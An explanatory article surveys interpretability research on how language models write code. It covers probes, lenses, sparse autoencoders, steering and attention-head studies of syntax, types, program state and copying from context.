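# How language models plan and trade off qualities when they write code: what interpretability research has found

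## How can researchers look inside a model while it writes code?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from everything before it. It can write programs the same way because its training text includes a great deal of source code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what happens inside such networks. They record the numbers a model computes as it produces its output, identify what some of those numbers represent, and change them to see how the text changes. When the text is a program, they want to learn why the model wrote one line rather than another, including whether it worked the line out, copied it, or fell back on a habit from training. Most of their tools come from work on ordinary prose, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys them at length.

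### One function, token by token

Take a two-line Python function:

```
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder after division, so the function returns true when `n` is divisible by 2. When the model has everything up to `==` and must supply the last symbol, the right choice is `0`. This decision is convenient to study because changing only the function's name, to `is_odd`, would make the right choice `1`.

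A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It might cut `def is_even` into `def`, `is` and `_even`, though the cuts vary between models. The model then swaps each token for a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each list has 1,600 numbers, as nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020) explains. Each list then passes through a stack of layers (48 in that model), which update it. Researchers call this changing list at each token position the residual stream, and they call any list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and position an activation.

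Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both read the residual stream and add something to it:

new x = x + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Because the layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written, ignoring some rescaling between the steps. Researchers can therefore ask what a single component contributed.

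The starting vector at `==` contains no information about the function's name. Information about `_even` has to reach `==` through attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads. A head computes a "query" q from the vector at `==`, and a "key" k and a "value" from that vector and every earlier one. It scores each position by q · k / √d, where d is the number of entries in q, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at `==`. If the weight on `_even` is large, the result includes information about evenness. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers have traced much of a model's recall of facts to it.

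After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix U that has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Why the weights and the output are not enough

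Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can recompute every step of this process, but the steps aren't labelled with what they do. One approach is to look at single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, and find what makes each one respond. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers can learn little from a high value.

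The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to a mixture of concepts is superposition. In this account, a model has to represent more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so it stores each concept as a direction (a vector) in activation space. These directions overlap slightly because they are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to each other. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since neurons can also come to respond to a mixture when the model has enough dimensions to represent every concept separately. Under either explanation, a single neuron is often the wrong unit to interpret.

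A model's output is easy to read but shows too little about how the model produced it. When completing a function that checks whether a number is even, a model could write `0` because it has seen that exact function thousands of times, because a similar function appears a few lines earlier in the file, or because it combined "even" with what it has learned about remainders. The code would pass the same tests in all three cases. The difference would appear only in an unfamiliar case, such as a function with a misleading name, which a test suite may not include. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't resolve this, because the explanation is also output, and researchers would need to know how the model produced that too.

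### Reading an activation

The oldest of the common tools is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. To build one for our example, the researcher would run many functions through the model, save the activation x at some layer and position, label each one "even" or "odd", and fit weights w and a constant b so that the sign of

w · x + b

predicts the label on examples held back from training. High accuracy means that the information is present in the activation, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

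Even that modest conclusion needs controls. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with random, untrained weights, so a probe accuracy of, for example, 87.8% means little without a baseline. One check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. A probe that still does well must be memorising its examples. The gap between its real score and its score on shuffled labels is called its selectivity, which tends to be higher for simple linear probes than for complex ones. A probe's failure is even harder to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that failing to find information is poor evidence that the information is absent. It may be encoded in a form that this type of classifier can't read.

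The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector x from a middle layer and multiplies it by U, as though the model had ended there:

logits at this layer = U x

nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and found that the middle layers often held sensible guesses, which later layers refined. Partway through a word beginning "aut", the guess at one stage would have made "autoreceptor", and only later became the correct "autoregressive". In our function, the lens might show at which layer `0` overtakes `1`.

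An example in the same post also shows a weakness of the lens. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to the last word. GPT-2 predicted "plasma", but the word appeared through the lens only in the last layers. The model must have kept enough information to reproduce the word, in some form that U does not translate. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the original lens "often brittle" and train a small correction for each layer. Both lenses are designed to show the next token, so they are poorly suited to finding anything a model might hold ready for later. The newer Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders are meant to address this by putting activations into words more freely.

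### Splitting an activation into features

Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end, with a large collection of activations and no labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It first encodes the activation x into a list of strengths z, and then decodes z into a reconstruction x̂:

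z = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

E and D are matrices and b and c are constants, all of them learned; ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and each entry of z gives the strength of one feature. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ (sum of the entries of z)

so the network pays for inaccuracy and also for using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance.

For example, a two-dimensional dictionary might contain the length-one directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 2) can be written as the first two directions at strength 2 each, a total of 4, or as the third alone at strength 2.83. The penalty favours the second option, which has a lower total and only one active feature. Dictionaries for real models have thousands or millions of features, and a person or, often, another language model must name each one by looking at the texts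 that activate it.

The names researchers give to features deserve some suspicion. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same sparse autoencoder twice from different random starts, often fewer than half of the features match. They also describe a feature for "starts with S" that can fail to fire on "short" because a narrower feature for that word fires instead. Features are a useful way to divide up an activation, but other divisions may be just as good.

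A transcoder uses the same machinery to imitate a computation. It reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out:

MLP output ≈ D z + c, where z = ReLU(E x + b) and x is now the MLP's input

This gives researchers features that stand in for one step of the model's computation, and these steps can be linked into chains. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. They substituted these features for the MLPs of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with over 80% confidence, but the replacement is still far from a copy of the original.

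For a single prompt, the researchers made the replacement reproduce the model's output exactly by freezing the attention weights at their original values and adding an error term wherever the features fell short. This method guarantees the match, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is right. They could then draw an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced each other and the output on that prompt. Each arrow's strength is the source feature's activity times the weight of its connection to the target. For a prompt that introduced a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" and opened a bracket with the letter N, the graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those features to "DAG".

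Even short prompts can give graphs with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes and reduced the explained behaviour by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues treat the pruned graph as a set of hypotheses to test on the original model. When they switched features off in that model, the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graphs, which is good, but individual arrows could still be wrong.

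The frozen attention is the limitation that matters most for code. A graph for our function could show information passing from `_even` to `0`, but not why a head at `==` attended to the name. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". Their graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found it by matching the two uses of "Aunt". Programs repeat variable names constantly, so this limitation may affect much of code-writing. The graphs also contain error terms, which have no inputs in the graph and which nobody can interpret.

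Computing costs have also shaped the field, and researchers outside the large companies have tended to study models they can afford to analyze. Barez and colleagues cite an estimate that a full set of cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. When Anthropic released its tools in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the demonstrations used Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which have roughly two billion and one billion parameters.

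### Changing an activation

The tools so far mostly observe. The others intervene, and several of them begin with a direction. The simplest way to find one is the difference in means. The researcher collects activations from examples that have some property and from matched examples that lack it, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = (mean of positive examples) − (mean of negative examples)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. The positive examples are (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1). The negative examples are (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives v = (3, −1).

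This v already works as a probe. Multiplying it into the positive examples gives 8 and 14, and into the negative ones 2 and 0, so any cut-off between 2 and 8 sorts all four correctly. It also allows steering, in which the researcher adds some amount of the direction to the activation while the model is generating text:

x → x + αv

The number α sets the strength. Starting from (1, 2) with α = 0.5, the model continues from (1, 2) + (1.5, −0.5) = (2.5, 1.5), halfway between the negative and positive means. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction.

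With real models, the examples need the most care, because anything else that differs systematically between the two groups will also end up in v. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for a direction for secure code. They showed a model two snippets for the same job, such as one that passes a user's input safely to a system command and one that pastes it straight into the command line. They then recorded the model's activations as it read an answer choosing one or the other. Fifty such contrasts were enough to find the direction in every model they tried.

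Ablation removes something to see whether the model needs it. The researcher can set a feature to zero, or take a direction out of the activation altogether:

x → x − (x · v / |v|²) v

For x = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1), x · v is 1 and |v|² is 10, so removing the part of x along v gives (1, 2) − 0.1 × (3, −1) = (0.7, 2.1). The dot product of this result with v is zero, so a probe along v can no longer detect anything. If the model's output gets worse in the expected way, the model was probably relying on what the researcher removed. If the output doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because models often hold the same information in several places.

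Activation patching borrows the replacement from another run. The researcher runs the `is_even` prompt and the `is_odd` prompt, saving all the activations. They then run `is_even` again, but at one layer and position put in the activation from `is_odd`. Let M be the logit of `0` minus the logit of `1`. The effect of the patch is

M (original run) − M (patched run)

If M goes from 4 to −3, the effect is 7 and the model now prefers `1`. Something at that spot carried the difference between even and odd. Repeating this at every layer and position should show the information at the name in early layers and at `==` in later ones. The method finds where a difference matters to the output, but not how the model computes with it.

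### Decodable is not the same as used

Probe and intervention results can look alike in a summary, but they support very different claims. In the two-dimensional example, if the model's later layers read only the second number of each activation, a probe on the first number would still separate the examples perfectly, because that number is 3 or 5 in the positive examples and 1 in both negative ones. But a researcher could set that number to anything without changing the output, so the probe would be decoding the property from a number the model does not use.

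Probes can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use in its output. Belinkov describes an experiment that trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews a study in which probes recovered the correct answer from models that had just given a wrong one. A probe that detects a bug therefore does not show that the model takes the bug into account as it writes code. Similarly, a probe that predicts a later line does not show that the model planned it, because the prompt may already make that line likely.

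Only an intervention tests whether a model uses a piece of information, but interventions can also mislead. If a researcher steers the earlier model, which uses only the second number, with v = (3, −1), the output may well change, but only because of the −1, which is there because one of the negative examples happened to have a 3 in second place. A researcher who had labelled v "evenness" would take this as confirmation. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but don't call it an explanation. They recommend comparing any direction with random ones and checking what else changes. A convincing study usually combines a probe or feature that identifies what to look for with an intervention whose effect is specific to it.

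### Which models, and which programs

Studies of code use both base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model is trained only to predict text, so given `def is_even(n):`, it continues with what is likely to follow. An instruction-tuned model, the kind most programmers use, is a base model trained further to follow requests such as "write a function that checks whether a number is even". This training changes the weights, and Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation that holds at one stage of a model's training may fail at another. A direction or circuit found in a base model therefore needs to be checked again in its instruction-tuned version.

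Many of these studies take their coding tasks from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a dataset that Google researchers published in 2021. It has about 1,000 short tasks, each with a one-sentence description, a reference solution and three tests. Our `is_even` function could be one of these tasks, with tests such as `assert is_even(4) == True`.

The main attraction of studying code is that a function either passes tests like these or fails them. Wendlinger and colleagues compare code with truthfulness, where a model may make a false statement and then correct itself, leaving the researcher to decide how to score the answer. Faults in code are also often local. Once the model has written a call to an unsafe function, the snippet has a security hole, and the researcher knows which token to examine. After an intervention, researchers can run a thousand programs in seconds and count how many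 still work.

Code is difficult to study because so many of its tokens are forced. Almost every model will put a colon after `def is_even(n)`, and brackets, indentation and repeated names are nearly as predictable. Few tokens involve a real decision, so a tool can score well on average across all tokens while missing every decision of interest. Forced tokens also make interventions risky, because an intervention that would only make a sentence awkward can stop a program from running. Wendlinger and colleagues expected steering to fail on code for this reason. In early trials, steering sometimes made the model repeat tokens, and they often had to make the sampling more random to stop it. In their main experiments, however, the models produced working code about as often with steering as without it.

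MBPP also has limits. Its tasks rarely need more than a few lines of code, while much professional programming involves changing one part of a large system without breaking the rest. Its problems and solutions have also been public for years, so a model may be recalling some solutions when researchers mean to study how it works them out.

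## What do models represent about the structure of a program?

Code has several kinds of structure that a model might represent. The line `return n % 2 == 0` has a grammar, in which `n % 2` forms a unit and `==` compares that unit with `0`. The variable `n` has a type, which here is a whole number. A longer function would also have control flow, the rules that decide which lines run and how often. When the program runs, it passes through a series of states. For example, if `n` is 7, then `n % 2` is 1 and the function returns false. Researchers have looked for all four in models' activations, and simple probes have found much of this structure. Since then, researchers have mostly debated how much of it comes from the probes themselves and whether models use it.

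### Syntax

Compilers represent a program's grammar as an abstract syntax tree. Each node is a construct, such as a comparison, and its branches are the parts of that construct. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried to recover the whole tree from activations. They first rearranged each tree so that every unit had two parts, then gave each pair of neighbouring tokens a number: the height of the smallest unit containing both. For our expression the numbers are

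```
n   %   2   ==   0
  2   1   3    1
```

The largest number marks the first split, between `n % 2` and `== 0`. Splitting each part in the same way rebuilds the tree. The probe multiplies every activation x by a matrix B, and training adjusts B until the squared distances between neighbours, |Bx₁ − Bx₂|², are in the right order. The probe uses other learned vectors to name the nodes.

They scored the rebuilt trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes the probe finds. On Python, the best model, GraphCodeBERT, reached 0.75, while a network with random weights reached 0.37. The best scores came from the middle layers, and the probe needed only 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions.

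RoBERTa, which was trained on English prose, scored 0.68 on Python, slightly above one of the code models. So some of the tree may be recoverable from patterns also found in prose, such as the way brackets and commas group words. The results also may not carry over to the models programmers now use, because those work from left to right, while the models tested here process a whole snippet at once.

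Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, challenged how earlier studies had analysed attention. Those studies counted an attention weight as a link between two tokens only if it exceeded 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of the weights. The remaining links matched the syntax tree well, but often because they joined a token to the next one, and neighbours on a line are nearly always related in the tree. Most of the tree's other relations were missing. When Anand and colleagues varied the cut-off, 0.05 gave the best balance between accuracy and coverage for most heads. At that setting, attention captured 30–40% of syntactic relations and about half of data-flow relations, which record where a variable's value comes from. The change also overturned an earlier finding that the last two layers capture syntax best, since the deeper layers did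 worse in models of the CodeBERT type.

The second assumption was that activations store syntax linearly, so a weighted sum of them can recover it. Anand and colleagues tested this with a method that sorts activations into clusters without training a classifier. A linearly stored property should produce one cluster per label, and they reported usually finding about twice as many. Their figures are more mixed, since four of the eight models produced exactly five clusters on one task with five labels. Non-linear storage should also make a linear probe miss some of the syntax, so it can't explain why the tree probe did twice as well on a trained network as on a random one.

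The study reports that attention linked keywords and punctuation to each other, and variable names to each other, but rarely linked the two groups. In one example, the keyword `if` attended to `is` but not to `ignore`, the variable being tested. The activations also poorly encoded the distance between a keyword and a name in the syntax tree, which distinguishes `if a:` from `if a == b:`. In GraphCodeBERT, accuracy at predicting this distance from the activations fell from 79% for the shortest distance to 49% for the longest. Models with billions of parameters generally did worse than small ones.

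Anand and colleagues went too far in concluding that the models cannot properly follow a program's flow. Information can travel from one token to another through a third, and a model that works from left to right cannot attend from `if` to a condition it hasn't reached. The study also covered only Python, and its largest model had 3.7 billion parameters.

### Types

Python lets programmers label a variable with its type, as in `n: int`, or omit the label. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied how two open code models, StarCoderBase 1B and 7B, fill in a missing label. They took files from GitHub on which a model predicted the type correctly, then made edits that should not affect the prediction, such as renaming a variable, until the model got it wrong. In one file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to change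 the prediction from the correct `dict` to `Repository`.

They took the mean difference between activations before and after such edits as a steering vector and tried it on new files. The model had got every one of these new cases wrong, so its accuracy without steering was zero. For the 1B model on Python, steering corrected these shares of the errors:

| Edit that caused the error | Vector from Python | Vector from TypeScript | Random vector |
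|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming types | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Removing other type labels | 48% | 38% | 20% |
| Renaming variables | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| All kinds of edit | 36% | 27% | 16% |

Lucchetti and Guha infer that the models have a real mechanism for working out types, which the edits had failed to trigger. The evidence is strong for edits that renamed types, but for edits that renamed variables, the vector barely beat a random one, which suggests that the model had been relying on the names. The test included no predictions that were already correct, so it couldn't show whether the vector would harm them.

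### One representation for many languages

The TypeScript vector did nearly as well as the Python one on some edits, so at least part of what it changes is common to both languages. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo of Durham University looked for components that might be responsible for this overlap. Python puts a variable's type after its name and Java puts it before, so a model has to attend to different positions to find the type. They searched three open models (Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B) for attention heads that, at a variable's name, always gave their highest weight to its type. Every model had heads that did this in Python, Java and Go alike.

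They then trained small classifiers to read the type from the residual stream at the variable's name. A classifier trained on one language usually worked on the other two, with accuracy of at least 95% in Llama 2 and GPT-J. The lowest accuracy was 72%, for transfer from Go to Java in Pythia. When the researchers switched the heads off, the accuracy of Llama 2's Python classifier on Python fell from 100% to 55%. The Java classifiers still scored 85–98% on Java but did much worse on the other languages, so some type information may have remained in a form specific to Java. This ablation measured what a classifier could read, so we can't conclude from it whether the models would have written wrong types without those heads.

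Evidence from Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) doesn't favour North and colleagues' suggestion that models might translate all code into something like Python internally. Their paper, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied the logit lens to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models translated code between seven languages. While CodeLlama was translating a Java loop into Rust, its intermediate layers gave high probability to words such as "range", "until" and "interval", which aren't keywords in either language. Across the translations, English words and programming keywords became likely about halfway through the layers, and the correct token became more likely than them in later layers.

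In a separate comparison of matching snippets, C# aligned best with the other languages overall, and Python aligned less well. The keyword counts may be inflated for C++ and C#, which have some of the longest keyword lists and so more chances to match.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. To find neurons specific to a language, they multiplied the size of each neuron's activation by the size of its effect on the model's prediction error, then averaged the result over code in that language. In each model, fewer than 0.7% of neurons qualified. Switching off one language's neurons sharply reduced performance in that language and had little effect on the others. A method borrowed from research on human languages was much less reliable. When they switched off the "JavaScript" neurons it found in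 Llama, the model's JavaScript score rose from 41% to 47%.

Yin and colleagues also report that the middle layers' representations changed least when the wording or syntax of the code changed, and that detailed syntax was hardest to recover from these layers. Hernández López and colleagues had found that syntax was easiest to recover from the middle layers. The two studies used different kinds of model and different probes, so a finding about which layers encode syntax in one model may not apply to another.

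### Control flow and program state

Tracking what a program does when it runs is harder than parsing it. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that a model can learn to track this. Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs for Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid. Each training example contained five starting grids and the five grids that the program turned them into, followed by the program itself, but none of the grids in between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

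As the model wrote, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes did fairly well, but they could also have done so if the activations contained only a list of the instructions so far, because a probe trained on the right answers could learn to work out the robot's position from that list.

To test this, they changed what the instructions meant. Under one alternative, "turn right" meant turn left and the reverse. Under a harsher one, all five instructions took on new meanings. The activations stayed the same, but new probes had to predict where the robot would have ended up under the new rules. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn any of these rulebooks equally well. The scores (an average of accuracy on the three properties) were:

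| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The consistent drop in probe accuracy is good evidence that the model itself had computed some of the robot's state. But the most powerful probe still scored 76.1% under rules that the model had never encountered, so the probe may have done much of the computation behind its original 82.3%. Jin and Rinard call this experiment an intervention, but it changed the probe's task rather than the model, so it doesn't test whether the model used the state. The programs also had no loops or conditions.

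Ordinary Python is also difficult to use for probing because the value being probed for often appears in the code. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, report one clear success using programs whose text did not contain the answer. Six models had to track a variable through these programs. When a model got the value wrong, a probe could recover the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the rate of guessing. However, the probe never did better than the model's own logits, which often ranked the right value second.

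The results were much weaker on real solutions to MBPP and a similar benchmark. In four code models, probes for a variable's final value did about as well as picking at random from the values already in the prompt. On a task about objects moving between boxes, probes recovered the starting contents 54–87% of the time but the current contents at most 29% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha attribute some of their negative results to the tests, one of which produced only 7 to 12 errors per model to study. There is little evidence so far that probes can read the running state of realistic programs.

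A model may hold a correct value in a form it can't use. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested this on short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the answer from the activation at the end of the prompt. They also copied that activation into a second prompt, which contained the question but not the code, and ran the model's remaining layers. If the model then produced the right digit, the activation held the answer in a form those layers could use.

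In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first succeeded an average of 10.7 layers before both tests did, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42%. Some of the gap could be due to luck, since the probe could be right by chance at any layer, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct results at two or three layers in a row.

The model failed at different points on different program structures. As function calls went from one level deep to three, the share of programs in which the answer became usable and survived to the output fell from 61.1% to 2.5%. The probe still found the answer at a similar depth in the model, but in most of the failures it never became usable. With longer arithmetic, the model more often reached a usable answer and then lost it in later layers. This happened in 25.4% of programs with two steps and 47.5%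 of programs with four.

The same team compared loops with unrolled versions, which write out every repetition as a separate line. Probes found the answer at about the same depth in both, but it became usable more often in the loops. For programs that updated two linked variables, the researchers copied the outputs of two late MLPs from the loop run into the matching unrolled run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's logit and fixed 13 of 70 wrong answers. An MLP output from an unrelated program closed 29.5% of the gap and fixed none. This is causal evidence that those MLPs affect the answer, though only in one model and one type of program.

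### Does the model rely on this structure when it writes?

It is well established that activations contain a lot of decodable program structure, including in newer systems. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, reports program representations in models trained to work as coding agents. The evidence that models rely on this structure to write code is weaker. The type-steering experiment changed a single label in an existing file, and the MLP experiment changed answers about already complete programs.

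Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for the same structure, the roles that variables play, in both reading and writing code. A "stepper" moves through a predictable series, like a loop counter; a "gatherer" builds up a total; a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. They used linear probes to distinguish variables that had a role from similar ones that lacked it, in five models from 2 to 12 billion parameters. The probes averaged 0.90, on a scale where 0.50 means the scores are uninformative. Giving the variables neutral names made little difference.

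However, much about a variable's role could be predicted from the surrounding text. For most-wanted holders, a classifier given only the characters of the code scored 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes. The researchers also edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81–88% of pairs, but they still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role.

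Vasson and colleagues then steered three of Google's open Gemma models on MBPP tasks. In the smallest, adding the direction for a role produced that role in at most 19% of the tasks where it was missing. Removing a direction had a larger effect, but mostly because it broke the code. In the largest model, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, and only 15 of those 131 programs passed their tests. Among programs that still worked, the chosen directions beat random ones by less than four percentage points, and the difference was never statistically clear. The directions did have some relevant effects. For example, adding the stepper direction raised the share of the smallest model's programs that used Python's `range`, a common way to write a counting loop, by 20 percentage points.

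The timing of the signal may explain part of this failure. The probes barely distinguished an original program from its edited version at the variable's name, and became reliable only by the end of the statement. A model reading `total = total + x` can identify `total` as a gatherer only after seeing the whole line, but a model writing that line has to commit to that role earlier. So a direction that represents what a finished line does may not be the one that led the model to write it.

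## How does a model find and use what is in its context?

Most lines of a program depend on other parts of the code, such as a function's definition or a value assigned on an earlier line. A model's context is all the text it can use as it writes, including the prompt and its own output so far. Because only attention moves information between positions, most research on how models find and use what is in their context is about attention heads.

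Suppose a file begins with a function for shipping orders, and 200 lines later a model has to call it:

```
def ship_order(order, carrier, insured):
    ...

# 200 lines later
ship_order(parcel,
```

The next argument should be a carrier, so a head at the comma needs a query that matches the key at `carrier` better than any other key. Most of the head's attention weight then goes to `carrier`, and the head copies that position's value to the comma.

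The match has to be strong. Say `carrier` gets a score of 12 and each of the other 2,000 tokens gets a score of 3. Softmax gives `carrier` a weight of e¹² / (e¹² + 2,000 e³), or about 0.80. In a file ten times as long, the same scores would give it only 0.29, because the tiny weights on irrelevant tokens add up.

It is harder to explain how the query and key come to match. The query has to encode something like "second parameter of `ship_order`", and the key at `carrier` has to match it. Attribution graphs with frozen attention leave this step out. Researchers have worked out parts of it with other methods, mostly in simpler settings.

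### Induction heads

The easiest case is exact repetition. If the model has written `ship` and the next token is `_order`, it can find the earlier `ship` and copy what followed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the discovery of a circuit that does this to a two-layer toy model in 2021. The circuit has two steps:

1. In an early layer, a head at each position copies in the identity of the token just before it. The vector at the first `_order` now records that `ship` came before.
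2. In a later layer, a head at the second `ship` looks for a position that has `ship` recorded as its previous token. It finds `_order`, copies it and raises its logit.

The second head is called an induction head. It doesn't depend on particular words, so it can complete a name that a programmer invented for this one file.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made the larger claim that these heads play a major role in how models of all sizes learn from examples in a prompt. The evidence for large models was mostly behavioural. Later work has supported part of the claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers ablated every induction head in three models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance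 but did much worse, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

"Function vector" heads carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats them and induction heads as distinct but correlated mechanisms, so induction heads are probably not the whole explanation of learning from examples.

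### Copying in real code

Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, studied how models respond to stubs, which are functions with a placeholder such as `raise NotImplementedError` where the code should be. Unfinished files often contain them. The researchers gave models 164 short Python tasks from the HumanEval benchmark and put one other function above each task. When that function was finished, the median model began its answer with a placeholder in 3% of cases. When it was a stub, the median model copied the stub's exact first line in 93–98% of cases, depending on the type of stub, and almost never used a different placeholder. So the models were copying the stub, not just inferring that the file was an exercise and choosing a placeholder of their own.

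Models can also infer from context whether code is meant to be finished. With no neighbouring code to copy, the median model wrote a placeholder in 61.8% of cases when a comment at the top of the file suggested homework, compared with 18.2% when the comment suggested finished reference code. Changing just one word in a file path had an effect in all 23 models compared.

The team then looked for the attention heads responsible in three models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they blocked attention from the point of decision to the neighbour's body in the 16 heads where it was strongest. This removed 28–58% of the neighbour's effect, while blocking random sets of 16 heads from the same layers removed at most 4%. Part of the effect passed through three other heads, which raised the logits of tokens that open a comment.

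Few of the important heads were induction heads. Zhang and colleagues identified induction heads with a standard test on repeated random tokens, and those heads accounted for only 7–13% of the positive effects of single heads. That share is approximate because patching heads together sometimes had a larger effect than expected from patching them one at a time. Still, even word-for-word copying in code seems to rely mostly on a wider set of heads than the standard induction circuit.

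The neighbour and the file comment also influenced the model in different ways. Blocking attention to the comment mattered mainly in the first half of the layers, and blocking attention to the neighbour mainly in the second. Steering along a direction for placeholders reproduced the whole effect of the comment but at most 23% of the effect of the neighbour. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a related result for prose, where late attention layers can copy a name by themselves, but only if they can also attend to the words around it.

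In real GitHub files, following the neighbouring functions was usually a reasonable guess. When there was a stub somewhere above, the median model wrote a placeholder or left the body empty for 34.5% of functions, close to the 34.3% that were stubs in the original files. But when the original function contained code, a stub above it raised the rate of false placeholders from 0.5% to 7.1%. Some of this accuracy may be recall, since many of the files were probably in the training data. The behaviour disappeared when chat models answered freely, so it mainly affects tools that complete code inside an editor.

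### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that fetch a fact from a long text. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. They counted a head as copying a token if the head attended most to that token in the needle at the moment the model wrote it:

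retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

An attention head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle (the text to be retrieved) scores 0.9. Only about 3–6% of heads averaged above 0.1, the cut-off for a "retrieval head". Fine-tuned models largely kept the retrieval heads of their base models.

When the researchers masked the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking random heads did much less damage. With a few retrieval heads masked, a model might include the needle's detail about eating a sandwich but leave out the name of the park. With more masked, it wrote a fluent but made-up answer. Masking also harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which a model keeps referring back to the question, but barely affected answers given directly from memory.

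If the same holds for code, a model whose retrieval heads miss the definition of `ship_order` would still write coherent code, but it would call `ship_order` with a plausible argument that the function doesn't accept.

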